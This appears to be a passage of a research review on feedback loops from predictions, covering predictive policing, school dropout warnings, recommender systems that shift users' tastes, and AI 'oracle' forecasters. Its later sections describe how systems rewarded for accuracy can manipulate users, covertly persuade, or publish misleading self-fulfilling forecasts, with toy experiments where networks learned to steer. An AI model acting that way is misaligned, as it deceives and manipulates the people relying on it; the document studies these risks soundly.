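This trial was a poor test for a feedback loop. The algorithm and the analysts worked in the same divisions during the same months, so if one day's patrols distorted the crime records, both would have used the distorted records later. The analysts may also have been sending officers back to the same places for years. According to The Markup, PredPol's founders did this research themselves and argued that the software was no worse than human analysts.

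*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) has better evidence on how patrols affect crime records. Jabri studied an American jurisdiction of more than a million people where the PredPol software marked 500-foot squares for officers to patrol. In November 2019 the department added two types of burglary to the crimes PredPol used, which changed the squares it sent to officers. The software kept calculating the old set in the background, so Jabri could compare squares that officers were told to patrol with similar squares that the old settings picked but officers were never shown.

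Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about three crimes per 1,000 squares. Recorded traffic incidents seemed to rise, although the evidence for this is weaker. Patrolling officers can deter burglars, and they can also notice broken taillights that nobody would have reported. A burglary forecast is therefore slightly self-defeating, while a forecast of traffic offenses could appear to come true because officers record more of them, even if no more are committed. Jabri concludes that whether forecasts undermine or reinforce themselves depends on which crimes the algorithm uses.

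She also found that the patrols widened racial disparities in arrests. Arrests of white people for serious violent crimes fell, without a comparable drop for Black people, and there were signs that more Black people were arrested in traffic incidents. If departments added such arrests to their forecasting data, they could end up sending still more officers to the same places. But Jabri measured only the first step, and neither field study followed a department through repeated rounds of patrols and new forecasts, so the evidence for a runaway loop still comes from simulations.

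### Chicago's list of people at risk

In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department gave its district commanders a list of 426 people whom a model had flagged as at high risk of becoming homicide victims. The model counted each person's links to earlier victims. A person had a direct link if police had arrested them with someone who was later killed, and an indirect link if the connection ran through a third person.

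Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) found in *Predictions put into practice* that commanders got almost no guidance on what to do with Chicago's list. Nobody mentioned it at more than two thirds of the management presentations the researchers observed. Most districts only told officers to contact the people on it. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* describes one such contact. Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no record of violence, learned that he was on the list when an officer visited him unannounced and warned him not to commit any more crimes.

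Saunders and colleagues compared people on the list with similar people who were not. Over the next year, those on the list were about 50% more likely to have an officer file a report of contact with them, but they were no less likely to be shot or killed. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting.

Chicago police explained that after a shooting, officers looked through the list for possible suspects. A prediction that someone might be killed may have made police more likely to suspect that person of shooting someone else. We can't tell from arrest records whether using the list helped officers catch the right people or led them to arrest people they already suspected. The list may also have led to more shootings, but Saunders and colleagues found no convincing evidence of this.

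The increase in arrests is uncertain because it rests on only nine people from the list and five in the matched comparison group. The two groups' risk scores also differed after matching, so the researchers adjusted for this statistically. The finding that the list didn't protect people is easier to believe, since officers had little to offer those on it. Only 3 of the city's 405 homicide victims that year were on the list.

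The program nevertheless grew. Upturn's *Stuck in a Pattern* reports that the list later covered almost 400,000 people, of whom almost 290,000 had scores that police said would lead to more scrutiny. If closer scrutiny leads to more arrests, and a model uses those arrests to calculate the next round of scores, the scores of people on such a list can rise even if their behavior doesn't change.

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

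From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimated how likely each middle school pupil was to graduate from high school on time. It used more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores and family income, and labeled each pupil as low, moderate or high risk. The state intended a high-risk label to get a pupil extra help, so that the prediction would not come true.

In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) checked the predictions for about 215,000 eighth graders. Nearly 97% of the pupils rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those rated moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those rated high-risk. The system ranked pupils well (AUC 0.80), but it underestimated their chances of graduating.

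To measure the labels' effect, the researchers compared pupils whose scores were just above or below a cutoff. They estimated that a high-risk label, rather than a moderate-risk one, raised the graduation rate by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). They estimated that a moderate-risk label, rather than a low-risk one, raised it by 2.2 points. Both confidence intervals included zero.

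After nearly a decade of warnings, the data did not show that a high-risk label helped pupils graduate, but they don't prove that the labels were useless. An increase of 5 points would be substantial, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The main comparison is also between pupils whom schools were supposed to help first and those they were supposed to help second, so it could miss a benefit that both groups shared.

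School counselors were the main users of the predictions, and they had much less power over the outcome than doctors in an intensive care unit. A doctor who expects a patient to die can turn off a ventilator, and the patient then dies. A counselor who expected a pupil to drop out could perhaps arrange tutoring, if the school had any to offer, but it might not make a difference over the next four years. Counselors were not required to do anything in response to a prediction. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state never told schools exactly how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what they did. About a third of districts did not regularly log in to see the predictions, but the results were no clearer among the districts that did.

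Chicago's police commanders also lacked instructions, but their officers could make arrests, and the evaluation counted arrest as one of its outcomes. Wisconsin's school counselors could not directly make a warning come true or prove false, because whether a pupil graduated or dropped out depended on what the pupil did.

The scores' pessimism seems too great to be explained by the warnings having worked, although successful help would make a correct warning look too gloomy. Of the white pupils whom the system gave about a 35% chance of graduating on time, about 80% did. Even the most optimistic estimate of the high-risk label's effect, 11.6 percentage points, would explain only a quarter of this 45-point gap, unless the label helped these pupils far more than those near the cutoff.

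The same pessimism could have led schools to help pupils in the wrong order. Pupils of color who graduated at the same 80% rate had scores of about 60%, so a school that strictly followed the scores would have helped the white pupils first. Perdomo and colleagues could not determine whether this widened the gap in graduation rates.

Some former pupils worried that the labels did harm. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), one said that by listing children as high risk, "you're not even giving them a chance". If teachers expect less of a pupil labeled high risk, the label could make dropping out more likely, even while extra help makes it less likely. The comparison at the cutoff measures only the net effect, so a small benefit could hide some harm of this kind.

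Such systems often have weak results. A federal trial randomly assigned 73 schools in three Midwestern states to adopt an early warning system or not. After a year, the schools with a system had slightly less chronic absence, but no fewer suspensions or pupils with low grades. A second trial, with 41 schools over two years, had similar results.

Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin didn't need individual scores to decide where to send help. Pupils at the same school had fairly similar chances of graduating, whatever their test scores or race, and five schools accounted for 10% of all the state's dropouts. The state could direct money and staff to such schools using only basic facts about schools and districts, and the researchers calculate that this would raise graduation rates at least as much as targeting individual pupils. It would also avoid labelling individual pupils. But a public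 list of high-risk schools could also have a feedback effect, if parents who can afford to live elsewhere start to avoid those schools.

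## Recommender systems and predictable users

A recommender system chooses which videos, posts or products to show each person, usually by predicting what they will click on or watch. Some AI researchers worry that such a system could predict more accurately by making its users easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe a recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. Learning more about its users would raise its accuracy, but so would changing their tastes or driving away users who are hard to predict.

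Companies mostly care about clicks and viewing time, though, and predictable users don't always click more. Someone who clicks on 30% of recommended videos is slightly easier to predict than someone who clicks on 60%, since forecasting the right probability gives an average squared error of 0.21 for the first person and 0.24 for the second. But the first person clicks half as often, and someone who never clicks is perfectly predictable but of no use to the company. Predictability benefits the company only when it helps the system find something the person will click on. For example, it is easier to pick a video for someone who watches football every evening than for someone whose interests change from day to day.

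### Next clicks and long-run engagement

Whether a recommender can learn to change its users depends on how engineers train it. Suppose a user clicks on 30% of cooking videos and 20% of football videos, but after seeing five football videos would develop a taste for them and click on 60%. Over 20 visits with one video each, showing only cooking videos would get 6 clicks on average. Showing only football videos would average 10 clicks, with 1 from the first five videos and 9 from the other fifteen.

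A system fitted to the next click will show cooking, because 30% is more than 20%. Its training gives the first five football videos no credit for the clicks that later ones receive. A system trained on total clicks over all 20 visits can learn to show football. Engineers often do this with reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and learns which ones bring the most reward over time. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) describes a simulation in which a standard algorithm of this kind learned to shift users' preferences.

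A next-click system can still change people. Someone shown cooking videos every day may come to like cooking more. But the system's training does not reward it for causing that change.

Some companies train their recommender systems to increase long-term engagement. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, tested a reinforcement learning system on a fifth of its short-video users in late 2024. Average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%, according to *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025). Pinterest has also reported higher engagement from training on what users do later, in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026). These results don't show whether the systems matched people's existing tastes better or changed those tastes, because either would increase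 use of the app.

### How a change in training can expose the incentive

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a behavior would improve a system's performance but training doesn't lead the system to learn that behavior. They built very simple tests to see when such an incentive stops being hidden.

In one test, a program repeatedly guesses two random numbers that average zero, so the intended answer is zero for both. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Always guessing zero gives an average squared error of 1 on each, or 2 in total. Always guessing just above 0.5 for the first number and zero for the second raises the error on the first to about 1.25 but cuts the error on the second to zero, so the total falls to about 1.25.

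Ordinary training adjusts the program to reduce its error in the current round, and programs trained this way kept guessing close to zero. Krueger and colleagues then kept the same measure of success but added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to guess above 0.5. A copy that happened to guess high had smaller errors later, so the procedure kept and copied it.

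Setting a program to ignore future rewards doesn't always work either. In another test, a program that cooperated lost half a point immediately and gained a full point in the next round. A standard learning algorithm set to value only the current reward should never have cooperated, but in three of five runs it did so 80 to 90% of the time, even without population-based training. The program tended to repeat its last action, so the reward for cooperating in one round often arrived just as it cooperated again, and it attributed the reward to the second action instead of the first.

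Ordinary product testing could expose the same incentive. Suppose a company tests two next-click recommenders for a month and keeps the one with more watch time. If one of them happened to change its users in a way that increased watch time, the company would be selecting for that effect without knowing it.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where seeing an article made readers more interested in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article visited less often. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but readers' interests also changed faster and by more. The audience typically ended up with a single type of reader. When systems with the same accuracy were compared, population-based training caused extra change only in those that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that less accurate systems couldn't exploit the incentive.

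The simulation shows that the training procedure can affect how much simulated readers change. It can't show that real news sites change their readers, because Krueger and colleagues built the readers' reactions into it. They tried to remove the incentive to change readers by rotating the programs through copies of the environment, so that any change a program made benefited its successor. This worked in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

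### Estimating changes in taste before release

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to check, before real people use a recommender, how it would affect their tastes. A model learns from past records how users' tastes change with what they see, then simulates how the same users would respond to the new recommender. This requires an assumption about how tastes translate into choices, since the records contain only choices.

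Deciding which changes are bad is harder, because people's tastes also change for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues judged the items users chose by three standards: the users' current tastes, their tastes at the start, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. The last is a rough substitute for having no recommender. They then trained a "penalized" system to do well on all three.

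The users were all simulated. They gradually adopted tastes that the recommender could serve well. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly, which made high engagement easier to achieve.

| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Next-click system | Long-run system | Penalized long-run system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
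| Tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run system got the most engagement, but its users were choosing things that had no value to them by their initial tastes. The next-click system moved users in the same direction, but less far. The penalty prevented most of the harm but reduced the long-run system's engagement by 30%, a loss that a company might be reluctant to accept.

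Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a long-run system would manipulate its users, so the table doesn't show how common such manipulation is. The estimates were also imperfect. For one unpenalized system, the learned model of users put the sum of the three scores at 7.17, when the true sum was 3.36. The method still ranked the penalized system far ahead. Nobody could check the estimate against real users' true tastes, and the penalty would discourage welcome changes, such as coming to enjoy jazz.

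### What records of real users can't separate

If someone watches more football each month, the recommender may be learning what they like, they may be coming to like football more, or they may have started watching it with friends. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 articles and concluded that it is hard to establish cause without a control group. Even experiments can be misleading, because what others watch and share influences people in the control group.

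Clicks are also an unreliable guide to taste. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), nearly half of the participants said they adapted their behavior to influence future recommendations. Some ignored content they liked so that they wouldn't get too much of it.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) used automated accounts to estimate what people would have watched if they had followed only the recommendations. Four bots watched the same 60 videos from a real person's history. One then watched that person's next 60 videos, while the others chose only from YouTube's recommendations. The bots that followed the recommendations watched less partisan content on average, and the difference was largest for people who watched a lot of far-right videos.

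This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations were not pushing those viewers further to the right at the time. But a bot has no tastes that recommendations could change, and the real person's later choices may have reflected years of earlier recommendations. The comparison counts that earlier influence as the person's own preference.

*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) studies feedback loops by simulating users' choices over two years, starting from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records. The recommender was retrained every month. Individual users' consumption became less diverse over time, which Barlacchi and colleagues attribute to the feedback loop. But this also happened when users ignored every recommendation, so recommendations can't be the whole cause. Diversity may have fallen because the simulated users often returned to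 items they had chosen before. Users who followed more recommendations generally ended up with more diverse consumption than those who followed none, especially on Last.fm.

Recommendations had a clearer effect on Amazon shoppers as a group. The Gini coefficient measures how concentrated purchases are on a few products. With one algorithm, it was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did. Purchases would be easier to predict in the more concentrated market, because a guess that someone will buy a bestseller would be right more often.

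### Experiments that changed the feed

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with almost 9,000 people on a site resembling YouTube for *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They found that slanted recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect on attitudes in the short term, but they couldn't rule out effects from longer exposure or on small groups of vulnerable people.

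A longer experiment on X did find a change. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made their political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations more conservative and led them to follow additional conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect, perhaps because they kept following the accounts they had found through it. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off could therefore miss changes the algorithm has already caused. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may have reacted differently for other reasons.

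The X experiment shows that a feed's algorithm can change users' opinions and the data it later learns from. It doesn't show that the algorithm performed better by making users more predictable. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm showed people more conservative posts. Those posts may have persuaded some users, whether or not doing so helped X predict their clicks. Party loyalty and hostility toward the other party did not change.

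### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how far a chatbot designed to persuade can shift opinions. The experiment gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For some of them, over eight weeks, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic fit naturally into a conversation. Others used an ordinary chatbot for the same period, and some of these then had one openly persuasive conversation.

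The covert arguments shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance. The single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a broader measure of opinion, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for the covert arguments and 0.36 for the open conversation. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect right afterward, and some of it may have faded later.

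The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade users covertly. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the topic. But lack of exposure explains only part of the difference, since the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who received the arguments. Users in the covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

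This result makes it less plausible that software can easily change people's political views without their noticing. It is weaker evidence about recommenders, because a chatbot usually waits for people to raise a subject, while a feed chooses what to show them. Velez and colleagues also gave the chatbot a fixed instruction to argue for a particular position. A recommender trained on long-run engagement has no such instruction and could learn to shift whichever tastes are easiest to change. But if its attempts annoyed people as the chatbot's did, the training would discourage those attempts.

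Small effects can also matter more to a company than to a researcher. The chatbot study estimated a 1-point effect, with an uncertainty range of −1.6 to 3.7 points. Kuaishou ran a test on tens of millions of people and detected a 0.021% rise in retention, which the company considers highly significant. Training and testing at that scale could reward changes in users that are far too small for an experiment with 3,160 people to detect.

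### Predicting, amplifying or replacing a preference

Suppose someone who slightly prefers cooking videos to football starts getting more cooking videos and clicks on more of them. If their taste is the same as before, the recommender has only predicted it. A company could check this by occasionally showing them random videos. If their taste hasn't changed, they should respond to random cooking videos as they did before, even as they click on more of the recommended ones.

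A recommender amplifies a person's preference for cooking if it makes them like cooking more than they otherwise would. Researchers at Facebook modeled this in 2021 and found that if people's tastes drift even slightly toward what they see, a small initial preference can keep growing. But amplification doesn't always increase engagement. When the researchers showed fewer videos with borderline nudity to people who had been seeing many of them, overall engagement rose by 2%. To measure amplification, a company would have to assign people at random to different recommenders for months, then show everyone the same videos and compare their responses.

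Replacement would mean that the person comes to prefer football and would not have done so without the recommender. Measuring this requires a record of their tastes from before they used the system, a comparable group that did not use it, and a way to distinguish a new taste from new information. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) reports a field experiment in which both exposure to an item and a recommendation made people more likely to consume it. Someone who watches a football match after learning that it exists may have liked football all along. Researchers would therefore need to compare responses to things people already know about, check whether that change in taste lasts after the recommendations stop, and ask people whether they welcome the change.

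A company could test whether long-run training causes such changes by giving one group a recommender trained for the next click and another group one trained for long-run engagement, with everything else the same. If the incentive matters, the second group's tastes should move further toward those that bring the most engagement. The company would also have to track people who leave, because an audience can become more predictable when its less predictable members quit, even if nobody's tastes change. Kuaishou and Pinterest already run large randomized tests of long-run training, but the results described here cover how much people use the apps and not what they like.

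## Forecasting systems rewarded for accuracy

A forecasting system can score better by changing events, even if its developers want only accuracy. AI safety researchers have long discussed "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions, which they hope could be very capable and still safer than systems that pursue goals in the world. But people act on an oracle's answers, so an oracle rewarded for accuracy can improve its score by giving answers that make people's behavior easier to predict.

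Forecasters are usually rewarded for accuracy with a proper scoring rule, under which someone who thinks an event has a 30% chance gets the best expected score by reporting 30%. One such rule is squared error, where lower scores are better. Another is the logarithmic rule, which scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers already train language models with the logarithmic rule.

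Both rules make honesty the best policy only if the report doesn't affect the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split the expected squared error into two parts that show why. Let p be the forecast and q the event's actual probability once the forecast is out. The expected error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

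The first part is inaccuracy, and the second is unpredictability, the error that remains even if the forecast is exactly right. The forecaster can reduce only the first part unless the forecast can change q. In that case, the forecaster may do better by reducing the second part, even if the forecast is less accurate.

### A forecast that starts a bank run

Suppose an AI system publishes forecasts of how likely a shaky bank is to fail, using invented numbers for illustration. If the forecast is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the bank's risk of failure is 30%. If it is 50% or more, it starts a run and the risk rises to 95%.

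A forecast of either 30% or 95% would be correct if published. The first has an expected squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the second 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The forecaster can therefore cut its expected error by more than three quarters, without saying anything false, by publishing the second forecast and starting the run. Its record will then usually include a confident warning that came true.

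The reward here is for certainty, whether the outcome is good or bad. If the calm bank had only a 2% risk of failure, a forecast of 2% would have an expected error of about 0.02, and accuracy would favor leaving the bank alone. The two options are equally good when the calm bank's risk is 5%. A forecaster rewarded this way would spare sound banks and push shaky ones into failure. (The FHA's manual also favored predictable neighborhoods, though nobody paid the agency for accurate forecasts, and rewards based on ranking create different incentives again.)

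Oesterheld and colleagues give a smoother version of this example, in which a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run and readers respond gradually. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the actual chance of a run once published. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected squared error, 0.09. Accuracy still gives the AI a reason to prefer the run, because announcing that a run is certain makes its actual chance 94.6% and lowers the expected error to 0.054.

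### When the best report is false

The AI in the newspaper example gets its best score by reporting a forecast that is wrong by its own estimate. The same happens in the earlier loan example, where R(p) = 0.05 + 0.5p and the only correct forecast is 10%. The best-scoring report is 0%, although the forecaster estimates that 5% of borrowers will default after that report.

| Example | Forecast | Actual probability | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected squared error |
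|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, depositors calm | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Bank, run | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Loans, correct forecast | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Loans, best-scoring forecast | 0% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |

Accuracy scoring penalizes small lies especially lightly. If the lender's forecaster reports 9% instead of 10%, then 9.5% of borrowers default. The half-point mistake adds 0.000025 to the expected error, but the lower default rate makes defaults more predictable, which subtracts about 0.004, or 160 times as much. The penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of the mistake, so it is tiny for a small mistake, while unpredictability changes roughly in proportion to the change in the forecast.

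Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some situations, even where there is only one correct forecast. They also show that the problem is typical. If outcomes respond smoothly to forecasts and the response function is drawn at random from a broad class, a correct forecast between 0 and 100% will almost never get the best score. The first bank example is an exception because depositors react only when the forecast crosses 50%, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing its forecast slightly.

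Under the logarithmic rule, the lender's forecaster would still misreport the risk of default, but by a different amount. The rule imposes an infinite penalty for giving a 0% chance to something that then happens, so the forecaster would not report 0%. Its best report is about 2%, and about 6% of borrowers then default.

For squared error and a yes-or-no event, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the gap between the best-scoring report and the event's true probability is at most the steepness of the response function times the report's distance from 50%. If raising the forecast by ten percentage points changes the event's probability by one point, the report can be off by at most five points. The gap can reach this limit when the forecast has moderate influence. For example, if the response function is R(p) = 0.125 + 0.25p, the best report is 0% and the true probability is 12.5%, the largest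 gap the formula allows.

They also calculated the best reports for questions with five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated response functions. The average distance between the report and the truth was 0.10, equivalent to overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven. These figures describe an ideal forecaster in random worlds. They don't measure how much influence a real forecaster has, which would determine the size of its errors.

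### Can a better scoring rule restore honesty?

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the designer knows a limit on how steeply the outcome responds to the forecast, some proper scoring rule keeps the forecast with the best expected score as close to the truth as the designer likes. Their rule makes the penalty for a misstatement grow exponentially with the forecast.

These rules make the stakes very uneven across forecasts. Suppose the response function has a slope of at most 0.5 and the designer wants reports within one percentage point of the truth. An exponential rule then penalizes the same small misstatement about 4,000 times as heavily near a forecast of two thirds as near one half. A human expert might be paid far more for precision near two thirds than near one half, and an AI might barely learn to forecast events with probabilities close to one half. Oesterheld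 and colleagues prove that stakes vary exponentially under every rule with this kind of guarantee.

The repair also does not stop the forecaster from choosing among correct forecasts. In the newspaper example, one version of the exponential rule would favor a report near 90%, and its mirror image would favor one near 10%. The designer could pick the second version, but would first have to decide that a bank run is the worse outcome.

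With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecast has little influence, the lowest error limit a rule can guarantee still grows at least in proportion to that influence. There is therefore no general fix for questions such as which of three candidates will win an election.

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) asked whether audits could keep forecasters honest. In his model, a forecaster pays an expected fine that grows as its report moves away from the honest one. In one version, which matches the loan example exactly, the expected fine for reporting p is (k/2)(p − 0.10)², and the forecaster's best report is 10% minus 0.4/k, or 0% if that is negative. With k = 40, reporting 0% would bring an expected fine of 0.2, five times what the forecaster would gain from it. But the forecaster still benefits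 from reporting 9%, because the expected fine for a one-point lie is smaller than the gain. Chan proves that no fine of this kind makes complete honesty optimal under a strictly proper rule, except when the honest probability is 0, 50 or 100%.

Whether a forecaster gains by overstating or understating a probability depends on how people react to the forecast. Chan also models an election in which a very confident forecast keeps the favorite's supporters at home and makes the race closer, so the forecaster gains by understating the favorite's chances.

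Chan's solution is to pay the forecaster a fixed salary and fine it for misreporting. Since its pay no longer depends on the outcome, the forecaster has no reason to influence the outcome. But an auditor has to know what the honest forecast would have been, and a fixed salary gives the forecaster no reason to learn more. Chan adds that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

Boeken and colleagues found a more practical fix for forecasts that apply to many similar cases. If a lender gives 100 similar borrowers the same forecast, it can estimate how unpredictable their outcomes were and subtract that from the squared error. On average, the remainder measures only the forecast's inaccuracy. The false 0% forecast then has an expected error of 0.0025 and the correct 10% forecast has an expected error of zero, so the honest forecast scores better.

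This method needs at least two outcomes for each forecast, and a bank normally fails only once. Even with many identical banks, forecasts of 30% and 95% would both have an expected error of zero. The forecaster would no longer gain from starting a run, but would have no reason to avoid one either.

### What ordinary training rewards

The forecaster discussed so far is an ideal one that considers every possible report, including its effects, and picks the one with the best expected score. Ordinary training doesn't require a model to do this. A developer who trains a model on questions about the past scores its forecasts against outcomes that have already happened. The forecasts can't change those outcomes, so training never rewards them for their effects.

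Training can fail to reward steering even if the model's forecasts affected the outcomes in the training data. In the loan example, retraining settles on the correct forecast of 10%, although a forecast of 0% would score better.

The reason is the derivative that training follows. If training holds the default rate q fixed, the derivative of the expected error with respect to the forecast p is 2(p − q), which is zero when the forecast is 10%. If training accounts for q changing with p, the derivative is 0.4 everywhere, so training lowers the forecast to 0%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, several methods that hold q fixed produce correct or nearly correct forecasts, as do prediction markets in which each trader is small.

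Such training doesn't prevent bank runs, but it doesn't steer the model toward causing them either. As in the redlining example, the result depends on the first guess. A model that starts at 40% will settle on 30%, and one that starts at 60% will cause runs and settle on 95%. The lower error at 95% doesn't affect which forecast the model settles on.

*Predictors as Agents*, an online essay, argued that a powerful predictor would choose whichever correct forecast was easiest to get right. Its author later withdrew the argument. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance to one self-fulfilling future and 30% to another, and the two then occur in those proportions. Because the forecast matches the outcomes, training leaves the proportions unchanged, even if the second future is easier to predict in detail. The model may drift toward futures that are simpler for it to learn, but training doesn't search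 for the most predictable one.

This is a good objection to the claim that every system trained for accuracy will steer, but it doesn't cover every kind of training. Suppose the lender uses reinforcement learning, and its model tries forecasts of 8% and 12% on separate groups of borrowers. If the lender acts on them, the expected errors are 0.082 and 0.098, so training will favor 8%, then still lower forecasts. But if the model is trained on questions whose answers are already settled, reinforcement learning doesn't reward steering either.

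Developers can also reward steering when they choose between finished models, as in the earlier product test of two recommenders. A lender that tested a model forecasting 10% and a model forecasting 0% on separate groups of customers would keep the 0% model. But if it scored both models on the same customers and acted only on the 10% forecast, it would keep the 10% model. The population-based training that Krueger and colleagues studied runs the separate-groups test automatically.

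*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists such selection, including economic competition between models, among the ways steering could arise without anyone intending it. Another is that a model might learn to search through possible forecasts and compare their expected scores, even if all its training data came from the past.

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes explain why past data can't rule this out. The data contain no cases in which the model's forecast affected the outcome. A model that ignores the effects of its forecasts and a model that exploits them would therefore make the same forecasts in training, and could differ only once people acted on those forecasts. They think a model that ignores all its effects is unlikely to arise by default, and they don't know how to make it more likely.

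*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a long study of how to use AI predictors safely, includes being "myopic" in its definition of a purely predictive model. A myopic model tries to get each forecast right without arranging events to make later forecasts easier. The study considers it plausible that many training methods produce such a model. But myopia alone would not stop the model from starting the bank run, because the run would make the forecast that caused it accurate.

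The argument from past data shows only that steering is possible. Searching through the effects of possible forecasts takes more work than estimating an outcome, and training on past data doesn't reward the extra work. Steering would be more plausible in a model that had already learned from other tasks to choose its actions by their results.

Some proposed training schemes would use forecasts made after release. Arun's *Recursive forecasting* suggests a way to get long-range forecasts from a model that optimizes only for near-term rewards. In August, for example, the model predicts its own September forecast of a November election. In September it predicts its October forecast, and in October it predicts the result. Each forecast is scored against the next one, and the last is scored against the election result.

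Arun warns that this scheme could reward self-fulfilling forecasts if the public sees them. In his example, several AI companies ask a shared system whether their competitors will stay cautious. It predicts that most will speed up, so each company decides that slowing down alone is too risky, and the forecast comes true. A prediction of caution might have come true too.

### Steering in experiments

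Hudson observed steering in a small simulated world. A neural network predicted what would happen after each of eight possible actions, and a simulated decision-maker tended to choose the actions with the best predicted outcomes. Training rewarded the network for accuracy on the chosen action and took into account how its forecasts affected the choice.

The network became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose. Its average accuracy across all eight actions improved at first and then fell sharply, because misleading forecasts could keep the decision-maker away from actions that were hard to predict. The decision-maker's results soon stopped improving.

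Hudson designed the training so that the forecasts affected the choice. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn to steer if training rewards it, but not that it would learn to do so in ordinary training. When Hudson removed that effect from the training of a network that had already learned to steer, the network steered less, which supports the objection about training methods.

Language models have also made forecasts that affected the outcomes they were predicting. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in a simulated asset market that economists had earlier used with human participants. In each of 50 periods, six forecasters predict the next period's price, and they are told that they will earn more for smaller errors. The current price is the average forecast plus a dividend of 3, divided by 1.05. If everyone forecasts 60, the value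 justified by the dividends, the price is 60. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so high forecasts largely fulfill themselves.

Some models settled on the justified price, while others produced speculative bubbles. In mixed markets, advanced models that would otherwise have forecast a price near 60 followed trends when other models did. Following trends could raise their earnings but also make prices more volatile.

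So the promised reward for accuracy did not reliably make the market more predictable. A forecaster who expects others to follow a trend may have to follow it too, which helps keep the trend going. Adapting to other forecasters in this way is different from choosing a forecast for its effect on the price. A forecaster in this market could try to steer the price, since raising its forecast by 6 raises the current price by almost 1, and its earnings depend on how close that price is to its previous forecast. *Machine Spirits* doesn't establish whether any model deliberately did this. A direct test would compare a model's forecasts in markets where they affect the price with its forecasts in markets where they don't.

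Toy programs have steered outcomes toward their predictions when their training rewarded it. The argument that language-model forecasters would do the same still rests mainly on derivations like those for the bank and the lender.

### Scoring only forecasts that nobody read

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed training an oracle only on forecasts that people did not see in time to act on. As Rubi and Johannes describe the method, the system randomly hides a small share of its forecasts until the answers are known. Because a hidden forecast can't change the outcome it predicts, training on these forecasts doesn't reward the oracle for influencing outcomes.

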